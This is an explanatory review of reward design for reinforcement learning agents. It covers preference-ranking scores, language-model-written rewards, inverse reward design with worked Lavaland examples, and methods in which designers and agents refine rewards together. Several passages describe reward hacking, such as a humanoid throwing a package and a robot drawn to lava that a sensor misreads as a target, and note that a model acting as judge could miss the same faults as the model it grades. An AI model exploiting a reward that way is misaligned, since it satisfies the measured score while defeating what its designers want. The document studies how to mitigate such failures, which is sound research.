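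Even a careful designer has trouble expressing a task as a reward function. Suppose a taxi earns reward in proportion to the distance it covers along the route. A taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Combining considerations is harder, because a minute's delay and a broken leg have no common unit. Knox and colleagues propose using money as the unit, and point out that the US Department of Transportation already puts a dollar value on a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020.

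The checks also take a lot of work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no general method for validating driving rewards besides these checks, but argued that driving is too complex for anyone to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

Knox and colleagues' second check gives a yes or no for a single pair of trips. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several behaviours, the program ranks the same behaviours by their return under the proposed reward, and Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree.

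In their example, a reward gives a successful drive 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. Four behaviours make six pairs, and the reward agrees with the person on five and disagrees on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

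Calculating this score doesn't require writing down the true reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score, provided that the behaviours in each pair start from the same situation. But the score counts every pair equally. In the example, the one disagreement is about whether to accept a 10% risk of crashing, and a reward that got only one trivial pair wrong would also score 0.67.

Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient in Hungry-Thirsty. They repeatedly chose between two reward functions, trying to match an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours. When they saw only the functions and the ranking, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and about half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time, and their workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

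The "expert" was a program that ranked the behaviours by the task's measure of success. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is perfect, but a real expert would make mistakes. Participants also only had to choose a reward, which is much easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people tuned reward functions themselves. When they were guided by the coefficient, their agents succeeded more often and they reported a 30% lower workload, but they still went through about 40 versions.

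### Rewards written by language models

A language model can go through 40 versions without getting tired. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published Eureka, a system in which a language model takes over the designer's cycle of trial and error:

1. The model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as computer code.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each one in a simulator.
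3. The program keeps the reward whose agent did best and collects statistics on each part of that reward.
4. The model reads the statistics and writes improved versions, and the cycle repeats.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that this approach matched or beat expert-written rewards on standard tasks of movement and handling objects. However, they object that the language model receives only numerical statistics. In one of their tests, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it to a target, but with Eureka's reward it learned to throw the package instead. The package still reached the target, so the statistics did not show the problem.

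Their own system, the Reward Design Agent, uses a model that can interpret video (GPT-5 in the experiments). The model first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and placing both hands on it. After each round of training, it uses recordings of the agents to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and describe what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the code.

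In one round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. In response to the weak hand contact, the model multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so progress earned nothing if either hand was off the package. Over several rounds of such changes, the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the package had been reaching the target almost from the start.

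Lee and colleagues compared the systems on 12 tasks for a robot arm and 4 for a humanoid. In the table, "success" means passing the benchmark's automatic test, and "alignment" is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the behaviour followed the instruction.

| Source of the reward | Arm: alignment | Arm: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
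| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| People (detailed reward) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the human-written rewards came with the benchmarks and stayed fixed, while both automatic systems revised theirs over five rounds using the same learning algorithm as the final test. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that this is a big advantage. Lee and colleagues also wrote the instructions for the humanoid tasks, so the designers of the original rewards had never seen the wording used to rate alignment.

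The comparison with Eureka is more convincing because both systems had the same language model, instructions and computing budget. In a separate test on two of the tasks, the team added the new system's features to Eureka one at a time. Watching the recordings raised alignment the most, from 0.35 to 0.82.

All this training takes a lot of computation. For the humanoid, the system tried eight rewards in each of five rounds, each with its own training run. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to avoid wasted runs by dividing the work. A language model proposes the terms of the reward, such as one for distance and another for grip, and a numerical search sets their weights, which language models do badly.

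Before any training, Yang and colleagues' program prompts a language model for several reward functions and counts how often each term appears, treating near-identical wordings as the same. A term that appears in eight of ten proposals gets an uncertainty of 0.2, and one that appears only once gets 0.9. The program discards proposals that repeat the same terms. It spends more of the search on uncertain terms, which may be mistakes or useful ideas that the model rarely produces. It sets the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which setting is worth trying next. Yang and colleagues report better rewards and a more efficient search than earlier methods across 35 simulated tasks.

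### Who decides what counts as success?

In all of these systems, a program chooses which reward functions to keep, so whoever defines its test now makes the designer's most important decision. In Eureka, the test is a success measure already written in code. Yang and colleagues' search also needs a score for each trained agent. Such a measure can be easier to write than a full reward function because it only has to distinguish good results from bad ones, not help an agent learn. It can still leave things out, as the thrown package shows.

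The Reward Design Agent replaces the coded test with a written instruction and a model's judgement of whether the agent followed it. This lets a person ask for things that are hard to code, such as pushing gently. But no person rated the behaviour in the experiments. GPT-5 judged the recordings during the search, and GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company, gave the final alignment ratings. If both models mistook the same bad behaviour for good, the search would favour it and the final ratings would not reveal the mistake.

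A success test that checks only whether the robot has docked would favour a reward that sends it straight across the rug, even though the owner wants no wheel marks there. An instruction to "go to the dock" would do no better, because a model judging the recording would count that trip as a success. If the owner adds "without touching the rug", the language model can write a penalty for it and check that it works, but the owner has to think of the rug first. Ranking recorded trips, as Muslimani and colleagues propose, might remind the owner about the rug if one of the recordings shows the robot on it.

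## What can an agent infer from the reward function its designer wrote?

Inverse reward design lets an agent work out which scores in a written reward function it can trust and which the designer never considered, such as the score for lava in Alice's function. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 version, the agent infers which true rewards could have led a competent designer to write the function.

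The method rests on the assumption that designers are likely to choose a proxy reward to the extent that it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good under the true reward. The assumption does not cover any other environment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, described the designer as someone who keeps adjusting a reward until the agent's behaviour suits the training environment. Nearly all the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey worked by this kind of trial and error.

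People interpret each other's words in a similar way. "Some of the apples are red" is literally true even if all of them are, but a listener concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The agent makes the same kind of inference by considering what other reward functions the designer could have written.

### What goes in and what comes out

Singh and colleagues' reward design problem is to find the best reward to give an agent, given a measure of success. Inverse reward design is the reverse problem of inferring the measure of success from the reward. Singh and colleagues let the reward differ from the measure of success on purpose, to help a limited agent, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer is the limited one and that any difference comes from the designer's mistakes.

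The agent needs:

- the proxy reward that the designer wrote
- a model of the training environment (its states, actions and transitions, but no reward)
- the set of proxies that the designer could have written
- a model of how an agent would behave in that environment under each proxy
- the set of possible true rewards, with a prior probability for each, meaning its probability before the agent takes the proxy into account

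Inverse reward design gives the agent an updated probability for each possible true reward function (the posterior) rather than a single corrected reward function. The agent still has to decide how to act on its uncertainty.

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the training environment can mean two things. If it is the place where the designer tested the agent, the designer can give the agent a copy. If it is the situation the designer had in mind, the agent has to estimate it, much as an employee has to work out what a manager was picturing when giving an instruction. The model also leaves out a useful clue, which is that designers tend to choose test environments that include the things they care about.

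Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives a reason for the designer to supply a reward function rather than some other kind of evidence, even though the agent will not take the proxy at face value. Nobody can directly control all the motors of a seven-jointed robot arm, and a person who tries may order an action that is not the best one under any possible reward. An agent that infers a reward from the order and then acts on that reward would never carry out the action. A reward function avoids this problem because some behaviour is always best under it.

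### From training behaviour to probabilities

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe behaviour by its feature totals, written φ, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells on a route. A reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature. The reward for a route, w·φ, is each weight times its total, added up. The observation model is then

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ)

where w is a possible true reward and φ holds the feature totals that the agent would produce, on average, if it followed the proxy in the training environment. This is the rule for a noisily rational person again, except that the person now chooses between reward functions. The proxy's own weights enter the formula only through the behaviour they cause in training. Two proxies that cause the same behaviour there are therefore equally likely choices, however differently they would score lava.

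Suppose the training map offers two routes to a target, one over 6 cells of dirt and the other over 4 cells of grass. The designer writes the weights (−1, −3, 0) for dirt, grass and lava. The dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −12, so the agent takes the dirt route, with feature totals of (6, 0, 0). To keep the example small, suppose the designer could have written only one other proxy, which would have sent the agent over the grass. Suppose also that there are three possible true rewards with equal prior probabilities, and that β is 0.5.

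For each possible true reward, the chance that the designer would write the observed proxy is

exp(0.5 × value of dirt route) / [exp(0.5 × value of dirt route) + exp(0.5 × value of grass route)]

| Possible true reward | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance of this proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (−1, −3, 0) | −6 | −12 | 0.953 | 0.4998 |
| B: (−1, −3, −8) | −6 | −12 | 0.953 | 0.4998 |
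| C: (−3, −1, 0) | −18 | −4 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |

A designer who wanted C would have been very unlikely to write a reward that sends the agent over six cells of dirt, so the agent gives C a very low probability. A has exactly the weights that the designer wrote, but the agent still can't tell it from B because both rewards give the same values on a map without lava. Raising β makes C even less likely but leaves A and B equally likely, because even a perfect designer could have written this proxy with either reward in mind.

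The agent is now confident that dirt is better than grass and completely unsure about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that uncertainty alone would not be enough, because an agent that doubted every weight equally would have no reason to treat lava differently from grass.

### The cost of the normalising constant

The denominator in the calculation above is the normalising constant, Z(w). It adds up exp(β × w·φ) over all the proxies that the designer could have written, and the posterior is

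P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior. Leaving out Z(w) would ruin the inference. The weights (10, 15, 0), for example, make both training routes worth 60, so a designer with that true reward would not care which one the agent took. Without Z(w), this reward would score e³⁰, or about ten trillion, against 0.05 for A. Dividing by Z(w) brings the chance of the observed proxy down to one half, which is correct for a designer who is indifferent.

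In the example, Z(w) was a sum of two terms, but a real designer has far more options. If each of the three weights could take 20 values, there would be 8,000 possible proxies, and the agent would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find the resulting behaviour. Weights can usually take any value, which turns the sum into an integral over infinitely many planning problems. The agent also needs a separate Z(w) for every true reward it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

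**Sampling other proxies.** The agent draws a limited number of alternative proxies, plans with each one and adds up only their terms. It can reuse the resulting feature totals for every true reward w it considers. The team found that also adding the behaviour that is best under w improved the approximation. Hadfield-Menell suggests this works because the largest term in a sum of exponentials accounts for most of the total.

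In the example, if the agent sampled two proxies and both happened to lead over the dirt, the observed proxy would look like an average choice under any true reward, scoring 0.5 under both A and C. Adding the best route under C, which is the grass, lowers C's score to 0.0009, while A's score falls only to 0.33.

**Imagining demonstrations.** The agent can instead compare the proxy's behaviour with all the possible routes through the training environment:

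Z(w) = [sum of exp(w·φ) over all routes]^β

With this constant, the posterior matches what a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning would give after β demonstrations. The agent works out what the proxy would make it do in training, treats this behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from it. A higher β represents more trust in the designer and counts as more demonstrations. The β of 0.5 in the example counts as half a demonstration. On the two-route map, this approximation again gives A and B probabilities of about 0.50 each and C about 0.0005.

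This shortcut may explain why some accounts confuse the two methods. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) introduces inverse reward design as learning from expert demonstrations. The demonstrations in this shortcut are a way to approximate Z(w), and no expert provides them.

### Acting on the uncertainty

Suppose the agent moves to a new map, where it can reach the target by crossing 2 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, or by going around over 7 cells of dirt.

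| How the agent scores routes | Through the lava | Around | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy as written | −2 | −7 | Lava |
| Average over A, B and C, weighted by probability | −6.00 | −7.01 | Lava |
| The worse of A and B | −10 | −7 | Around |

The agent that averages crosses the lava, even though it assigns some probability to lava being terrible, because its average weight for lava is −4 and five extra cells of dirt would reduce its reward by 5. With linear rewards, planning for the average outcome is the same as planning with a single reward function made of the average weights, so the agent's uncertainty no longer affects its choice. On AXRP, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that maximising expected reward is the standard advice in decision theory. Hadfield-Menell replied that in practice it would not lead to very different behaviour from following the proxy. Under the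 robot's probabilities, unfamiliar terrain is as likely to be something helpful, such as a magic carpet, as something harmful like lava.

In this example, the detour saves 3 points if B is the true reward and wastes 5 if A is, so the cautious agent loses 1 point on average. Caution is worthwhile only if the prior understates how common or severe disasters are. An agent that maximized its average reward would also have taken the detour if it had thought B more than 62.5% likely, or if B's penalty for lava had been 20. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that the team chose its bell-shaped prior for convenience, and that a better one would allow for extreme failures. Filan noted that just making extremes more likely would not help if extremely good outcomes became more likely too. Hadfield-Menell defended planning for the worst as a way to account for disasters without specifying how likely each one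 is.

The team's cautious agent draws a set of possible rewards from the posterior and looks for the route that scores best under the worst of them. It can pick the worst reward once for the whole route or separately for each step. Suppose a map also has deep water, and the agent has drawn one reward that subtracts 8 points for lava and another that subtracts 8 for water. A route that crosses one cell of each loses 8 points under either reward, but 16 if the agent picks the worst reward at each step. An agent that judges whole routes counts both penalties only if a single reward in its sample penalises both hazards. In the team's tests, judging each step separately was much more reliable.

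### Why caution needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at planning for the worst case "totally failed", and the cause took a long time to find. The observation model depends only on how the training routes compare. Adding the same number to the value of every route leaves the posterior unchanged, so each reward that the agent draws includes an arbitrary constant. An agent that averages over the rewards is largely unaffected, because each constant shifts all routes equally, but when an agent plans for the worst case, the constants can determine which reward counts as the worst.

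Suppose the agent draws A and a version of B that adds 100 to every route's reward. This version ranks all routes exactly as B does.

| | Under A | Under B plus 100 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −2 | 90 | −2 |
| Around | −7 | 93 | −7 |
| Through the lava, minus the training route | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Around, minus the training route | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the top two rows, A is the worse reward for both routes, so the agent ignores B and crosses the lava, even though only B could have led it to go around. In the bottom two rows, the agent first subtracts the value that each reward gives to the original training route of 6 dirt cells, which is −6 under A and 94 under the shifted B. This cancels the constant added to B, and the agent goes around. The subtraction would also protect the agent if it drew C. Without it, C's score of −21 for the long dirt route would make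 the agent cross the lava. After the subtraction, the worst scores are −3 for going around and −4 for the lava, so the agent would still go around.

Choosing the reference point amounts to choosing a default. The reference route always scores zero, so a different route can beat it only by being better under every reward in the sample. If the lava route were the reference, the agent would take it, because A makes going around 5 points worse. Hadfield-Menell compares three options:

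- The starting state. When the agent is very unsure, it tends to stay where it is.
- The feature totals from training. The agent falls back on behaviour like the behaviour it would have shown there.
- All the routes available on the new map. This corrects for how much reward each candidate makes available overall.

The training totals worked best, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps that the agent could usually find a comparable route. On very different maps, another default might work better. The designer has to supply the default because it tells the agent what to do when the proxy isn't informative enough, so the agent can't infer it from the proxy. When Filan worried that an agent that interprets its instructions would be hard to predict, Hadfield-Menell replied that the designer can use the reference point to specify the predictable part.

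### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The true reward favoured reaching the target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. The team measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared robots that followed the proxy literally with robots that used either approximation and then planned for the worst case.

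In two of the four conditions, the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain:

- Side effects: the robot could recognise lava, but had never met it in training, as in the worked example.
- Reward hacking: the robot had two sensors, which agreed about every cell in training. On the test maps, lava looked like a target to the sensor that the proxy relied on and like grass to the other. A literal robot would head for the lava. The cautious robot reasoned that the designer could just as well have put the weights on the other sensor, and went to a target that both sensors recognised.

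In the other two conditions, the robot had no feature for lava or any other terrain. Each cell produced 50 numbers, drawn at random around an average that depended on the terrain. A program simulated a designer who wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten about lava.

- Raw observations: the program took 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fitted a linear formula that predicted the reward from the 50 numbers.
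- Classifier: the program trained a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, and attached the three rewards to the labels.

The robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robots, both in the two conditions with known features and with raw observations. Lava produces readings unlike those of the three known terrains, so formulas that score the known terrains alike can score lava very differently. Planning for the worst of these formulas keeps the robot away from lava, even though nobody told it that lava exists. The published paper shows the rates only in a bar chart, without exact figures. The chart's scale goes up to 40% of runs for known features and 80% for hidden ones, so the hidden-feature tests were evidently harder.

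The classifier condition was the most difficult for every robot, for two reasons. First, the classifier had to give each lava cell one of three labels, and one false "target" was enough to attract a literal robot. If a map had five lava cells and the classifier labelled each at random, the chance of at least one false target would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Second, the cautious robot was looking for a reward that was a linear formula of the 50 numbers, but the proxy now depended on labels. The robot had to find formulas that reproduced the label-based behaviour before it could discover that they gave lava different rewards. In the raw-observation condition, the proxy was already such a formula.

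These results show that the inference can work as intended, although no person wrote a reward function for any of the robots. They don't show how much caution hindered the robots. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score, and the team did not report how often the cautious robots reached the target or how much longer their routes were. The team also chose the planning method by comparing six versions on the two conditions with known features, then reported results for the same conditions, which probably makes the method look better there than it is. The success with raw observations is stronger evidence because the team did not use the hidden-feature conditions to choose the method.

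### Where the method breaks down

A cautious agent avoids unfamiliar things, whether they are good or bad. If the unknown terrain in the earlier example had been worth +8, the short route would have scored 6 and the detour −7, so the cautious robot would have given up 13 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids a giant pot of gold. They expected agents to do better by asking the designer about unfamiliar things, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and later methods aim to do.

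The true reward also has to be among those the agent considers, and the team considered only linear rewards. They warn that this would fail if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values. In their pictures, lava is red, grass is green and targets are yellow. Pure yellow is red plus green, so a reward that only weights the three colours must give a target the sum of the scores for lava and grass. No such reward can make lava terrible, grass slightly bad and the target good, so an agent restricted to these rewards would never consider the true one, however carefully it calculated its posterior.

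Planning is another bottleneck, because the agent has to solve a planning problem repeatedly to interpret the proxy. This is feasible on a small grid, but for larger environments Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped to use approximate planning or learned shortcuts. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell still thought that existing Bayesian inference methods could not track this kind of uncertainty well enough for highly advanced systems.

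The model of the designer is also simple. It treats errors as independent, but real designers share habits, such as neglecting how rewards add up, which Booth and colleagues found among experts. An agent using this model would treat a proxy reward with that mistake as strong evidence for the wrong true reward.

The method is best suited to rewards that work in training and fail elsewhere, like many of the faulty ones those experts wrote. But if a mistake already affects behaviour in training, the agent treats the bad behaviour as evidence of what the designer wants. On the six-cell floor, the written reward sends the robot across the rug. Suppose the designer trained the robot on that floor and could have written a reward for either route. With β set to 2, the robot's belief that its owner minds about the rug falls from 50% to 0.2%, but with β set to 0.1, it falls only to 44%. If the training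 floor had no rug, the robot would remain unsure, and a cautious one would take the detour.

### Does it eliminate reward hacking?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim only that inverse reward design can help to mitigate reward hacking. Their robots went onto the deceptive cells less often, in a test with two sensors and one kind of trap. These experiments do not support the description in Li's survey of the method as "eliminating the issue of reward hacking". Arzate Cruz and Igarashi wrote more accurately in their earlier survey that reward hacking problems "lessen". Li also credits the method to Sören Mindermann and colleagues, who developed the version in which the designer answers questions.

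Both surveys list a model of the test environment among the inputs to the inference, but the original uses the training environment. Using the test environment would greatly change the result in the worked example. The agent would interpret its proxy as if the designer had written it for the map with lava. The proxy leads through the lava on that map, so the agent would conclude that the designer probably did not object to crossing it. The probability of B, the only candidate that penalises lava, would be about 9% instead of 50%.

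No work from 2024 to 2026 appears to have scaled inverse reward design to large environments or language models. The 2024 overview that described it as learning from demonstrations still lists the computation needed for planning and the simplified assumptions as obstacles to using it in complex settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a related idea, making the agent learn less from situations where its reward is probably far from the true one. An earlier extension, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), keeps the original inference but gives it more evidence by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments.

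## How can designer and agent improve a reward function together?

In inverse reward design, the designer writes one reward function and the agent works out alone what it might mean. The agent can learn from that function which behaviour was best on the training map, but hardly anything about how the designer would rank the others. It can learn more if the designer stays involved.

### Asking about flights that Alice does not want

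In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Sören Mindermann and colleagues imagine Alice writing a reward function for a program that books flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She begins by penalising only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty of 5 for stops, and the program switches to a $7 nonstop flight, which is the one she wants. Alice thinks she has finished, but her reward function still ignores overnight flights, so when the program chooses from a new list of flights, it buys an overnight one because it is cheaper.

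Treating her reward as evidence would not prevent this. The agent would learn that Alice prefers the $7 flight to everything else on the first list, which is true whether or not she minds flying at night. It needs to know how she ranks the flights she rejected.

Mindermann and colleagues therefore offer Alice a few reward functions and ask which she would use if she had no others. In their example, both functions ignore stops. One leads the program to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but she prefers the second. If the two flights are otherwise alike, avoiding an overnight flight must be worth more than $2 to her.

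The agent interprets each answer with the observation model from inverse reward design. This takes much less computation than before, because the normalising constant covers only the reward functions in the question instead of every reward function Alice could have written. The agent can also learn more in the long run from small questions. If ten reward functions lead to ten different behaviours and Alice makes no mistakes, asking her for the best one has ten possible answers. Asking her about two at a time can eventually reveal the full ranking, which has 3,628,800 possible orders.

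### Which question to ask

The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew Alice's true reward

It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. Suppose the agent gives even odds to two hypotheses, that Alice would pay $3 to avoid a night flight and that she doesn't mind. With β set to 1 and rewards in dollars, three possible questions compare as follows:

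| Flights that the two reward functions lead to | Uncertainty about the answer | Remaining if the agent knew her reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 overnight or $8 daytime | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Two identical $7 daytime flights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $7 daytime or $20 daytime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The second question has the least predictable answer, but only because Alice would be guessing. Subtracting the second term removes this kind of uncertainty.

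Checking every possible set of functions would take too long, so the program builds a set by repeatedly adding the function that raises the gain most. In tests, this worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random sets. Mindermann and colleagues designed a second kind of question, in which the program fixes most of the weights and Alice sets one or a few. They suggest giving her sliders so that she can see how each change affects the behaviour.

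They tested the method with 20 questions on each of two tasks. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In the other, it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects and had to approach the hot ones and avoid the cold ones. After as few as five questions, even small sets drawn at random led to less regret in new environments than full inverse reward design, though larger sets revealed more at first. Sets chosen for their expected gain did substantially better than random ones.

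A program simulated all the answers using the same β that the agent assumed, so the agent had an unusually accurate model of its designer. The simulated designer also judged large sets as easily as small ones, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. They also acknowledge that their questions cannot solve the lava problem. Without lava on the training map, the agent can learn nothing about lava from Alice's choices, so she would have to see another environment.

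### One reward for each environment

Designers usually test a single reward in several environments and tune it until it works in all of them. A change that fixes the agent's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ellis Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and have the agent combine them.

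Averaging the weights would not work. Suppose a robot can cross three cells of dirt or three of grass on one map, and three cells of grass or three of gravel on another. The designer prefers dirt to grass and grass to gravel. For the first map she writes the weights (−1, −3, 0) for dirt, grass and gravel, leaving gravel at 0 because that map has none. For the second she writes (0, −1, −3). The average is (−0.5, −2, −1.5), which ranks gravel above grass.

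The agent instead treats each reward as evidence that the behaviour it produced was good on that map. For every possible true reward, it calculates the chance of seeing each written reward and multiplies the results. Suppose β is 1 and the designer's only alternative on each map was a reward that led over the other terrain:

| Possible true reward | Chance of the first written reward | Chance of the second | Product |
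|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2, −3) | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.91 |
| (−0.5, −2, −1.5), the average | 0.989 | 0.182 | 0.18 |

If the agent considered both equally likely beforehand, it now considers the first five times as likely as the second. The multiplication assumes that the designer's mistakes on different maps are independent.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method in two studies with people. In one, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the rewards for a grid task on five maps, both for each map separately and for all five together. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. On average across the studies, separate rewards took 51.4% less time to design than a single shared reward and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The inference alone could not explain the improvement, because separate rewards still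 led to significantly less regret when the team applied the same inference to the single reward.

However, the participants could see the path they were supposed to produce. They did not have to decide what they wanted or notice that anything was missing, so the studies measured only how well people can turn a known behaviour into numbers.

In three further experiments on grids, with 80 people each, separate rewards cut time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6% on average. They helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. The advantage nearly disappeared with all five, because each map was then as difficult as the whole job, and with only two, because the trade-offs were then easy with either method. With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the saving in time was not statistically significant, though regret was still lower.

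### Environments proposed by the agent

Someone still has to choose the environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, give this job to the agent:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the newest environment, or in all the environments so far.
2. The program updates its probabilities for the possible true rewards.
3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random and estimates how much the designer's next reward would reduce its uncertainty in each case.
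4. It shows the designer the most informative candidate, and the cycle repeats.

An environment is informative if the rewards that still seem plausible would lead to different behaviour there. The current reward often fails in such environments, although the program does not search for failures directly. In the lava example, the agent would benefit from proposing a map with a short cut through lava, but it can do so only if someone has included lava among the environments it draws from. He and Dragan warn that the robot may still fail after deployment if it meets situations very different from those available during development.

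He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car merging into the leftmost lane of a three-lane road, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward weighed six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. They compared the method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. Over nine rounds with simulated designers, the environments the method proposed led to lower regret than either alternative. The agent's inferred reward also did better than the designer's latest reward taken literally. Crowded roads were not always the most useful. In one example, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other cars.

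He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. No true reward was available for measuring regret, so they counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, speeding and driving off the road. Rewards designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations. But some of the environments that experts rated as the clearest failures involved no violation, for example when the car narrowly missed another, so a search for violations would have overlooked them. The study supports the method in one small task, with designers who already knew a lot about robots.

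The proposals take a lot of computation. With 500 sampled rewards and 64 candidate environments, the program solves 32,000 planning problems each time, which took about four minutes with a simple model of the car. The method would be impractical if each problem required training an agent by reinforcement learning, and He and Dragan leave this unsolved. *CRED* (2026) applies a similar idea to comparisons, designing both the environment and the two routes that a person compares in it.

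### A written reward plus a correction

A designer can also write one reward and leave the revisions to a program that learns from comparisons:

corrected reward = written reward + learned correction

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) keep the starting reward fixed and use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a neural network that corrects it. The starting reward can come from a person, a language model or demonstrations. The correction at each step lies between −1 and 1, which is too small to offset errors in a starting reward with much larger values, so the program scales such rewards down first.

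In most of the experiments, a program answered the comparisons using the true reward. On two robot-arm tasks, agents trained only on the starting reward succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents trained on the corrected reward reached 100%. The starting reward also made the method less sensitive to wrong answers. When 10% of the answers in a button-pressing task were wrong, an existing method that learned its reward entirely from comparisons succeeded 16% of the time. With a hand-written starting reward, the success rate was 98.8%. When 15% of the answers were wrong, the rates fell to 2.3% and 46%.

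The method worked even when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a useful starting reward. The network receives the starting reward's value as an input, so it can learn that low values indicate good behaviour.

They also tested the method with five volunteers, who made 400 comparisons while a simulated arm learned to open a window. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often than it did with the same number of comparisons but no starting reward. However, the screen showed each clip's cumulative reward as a rough guide. If this was the task's true reward, the volunteers had information that a real designer would not have.

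In another experiment, the team trained agents in simulation with simulated answers, then transferred them to a real robot arm. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a block and moved it to a target in 95% of attempts, while the method without a starting reward never succeeded. On two simpler tasks, both methods ended with success rates of at least 90%.

### Why it matters which score changes

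Most of Cao and colleagues' starting rewards led the robot roughly towards its goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) deals with written rewards that lead to very bad behaviour. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also learns a correction from comparisons, but it requires a reference policy. This can be a simple existing policy, such as one copied from a few demonstrations. In each round, the program trains an agent on the corrected reward and asks a person to compare the agent's runs with the reference policy's.

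Suppose a robot can reach its dock by three routes, and the reference policy always goes through the kitchen:

| Route | Score under the written reward | Owner's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | 10 | Worst |
| Through the hall | 6 | Best |
| Through the kitchen | 3 | Second |

The robot first goes over the rug, and the owner prefers the kitchen run. A correction that raises the kitchen's score above 10 fits her answer, but the robot will then copy the reference policy and never try the hall. A correction that lowers the rug's score below 3 also fits her answer, and the robot will next try the hall, which is the best route. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar example with many more options to prove that one comparison can be enough where the number of random comparisons needed would be proportional to the number of options.

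Their loss function favours lowering the score of the rejected run. It has three parts:

- the Bradley–Terry loss for the corrected reward, over all the comparisons
- a penalty for changing the score of either run if the written reward already ranked the pair correctly
- a penalty for changing the score of the preferred run if the written reward ranked the pair wrongly

Each penalty is the square of the correction's total over a run, averaged over the relevant pairs. In the example, the third part penalizes raising the kitchen's score but not lowering the rug's. The penalties get weaker as the written reward's correct rankings accumulate, so the comparisons can eventually override them.

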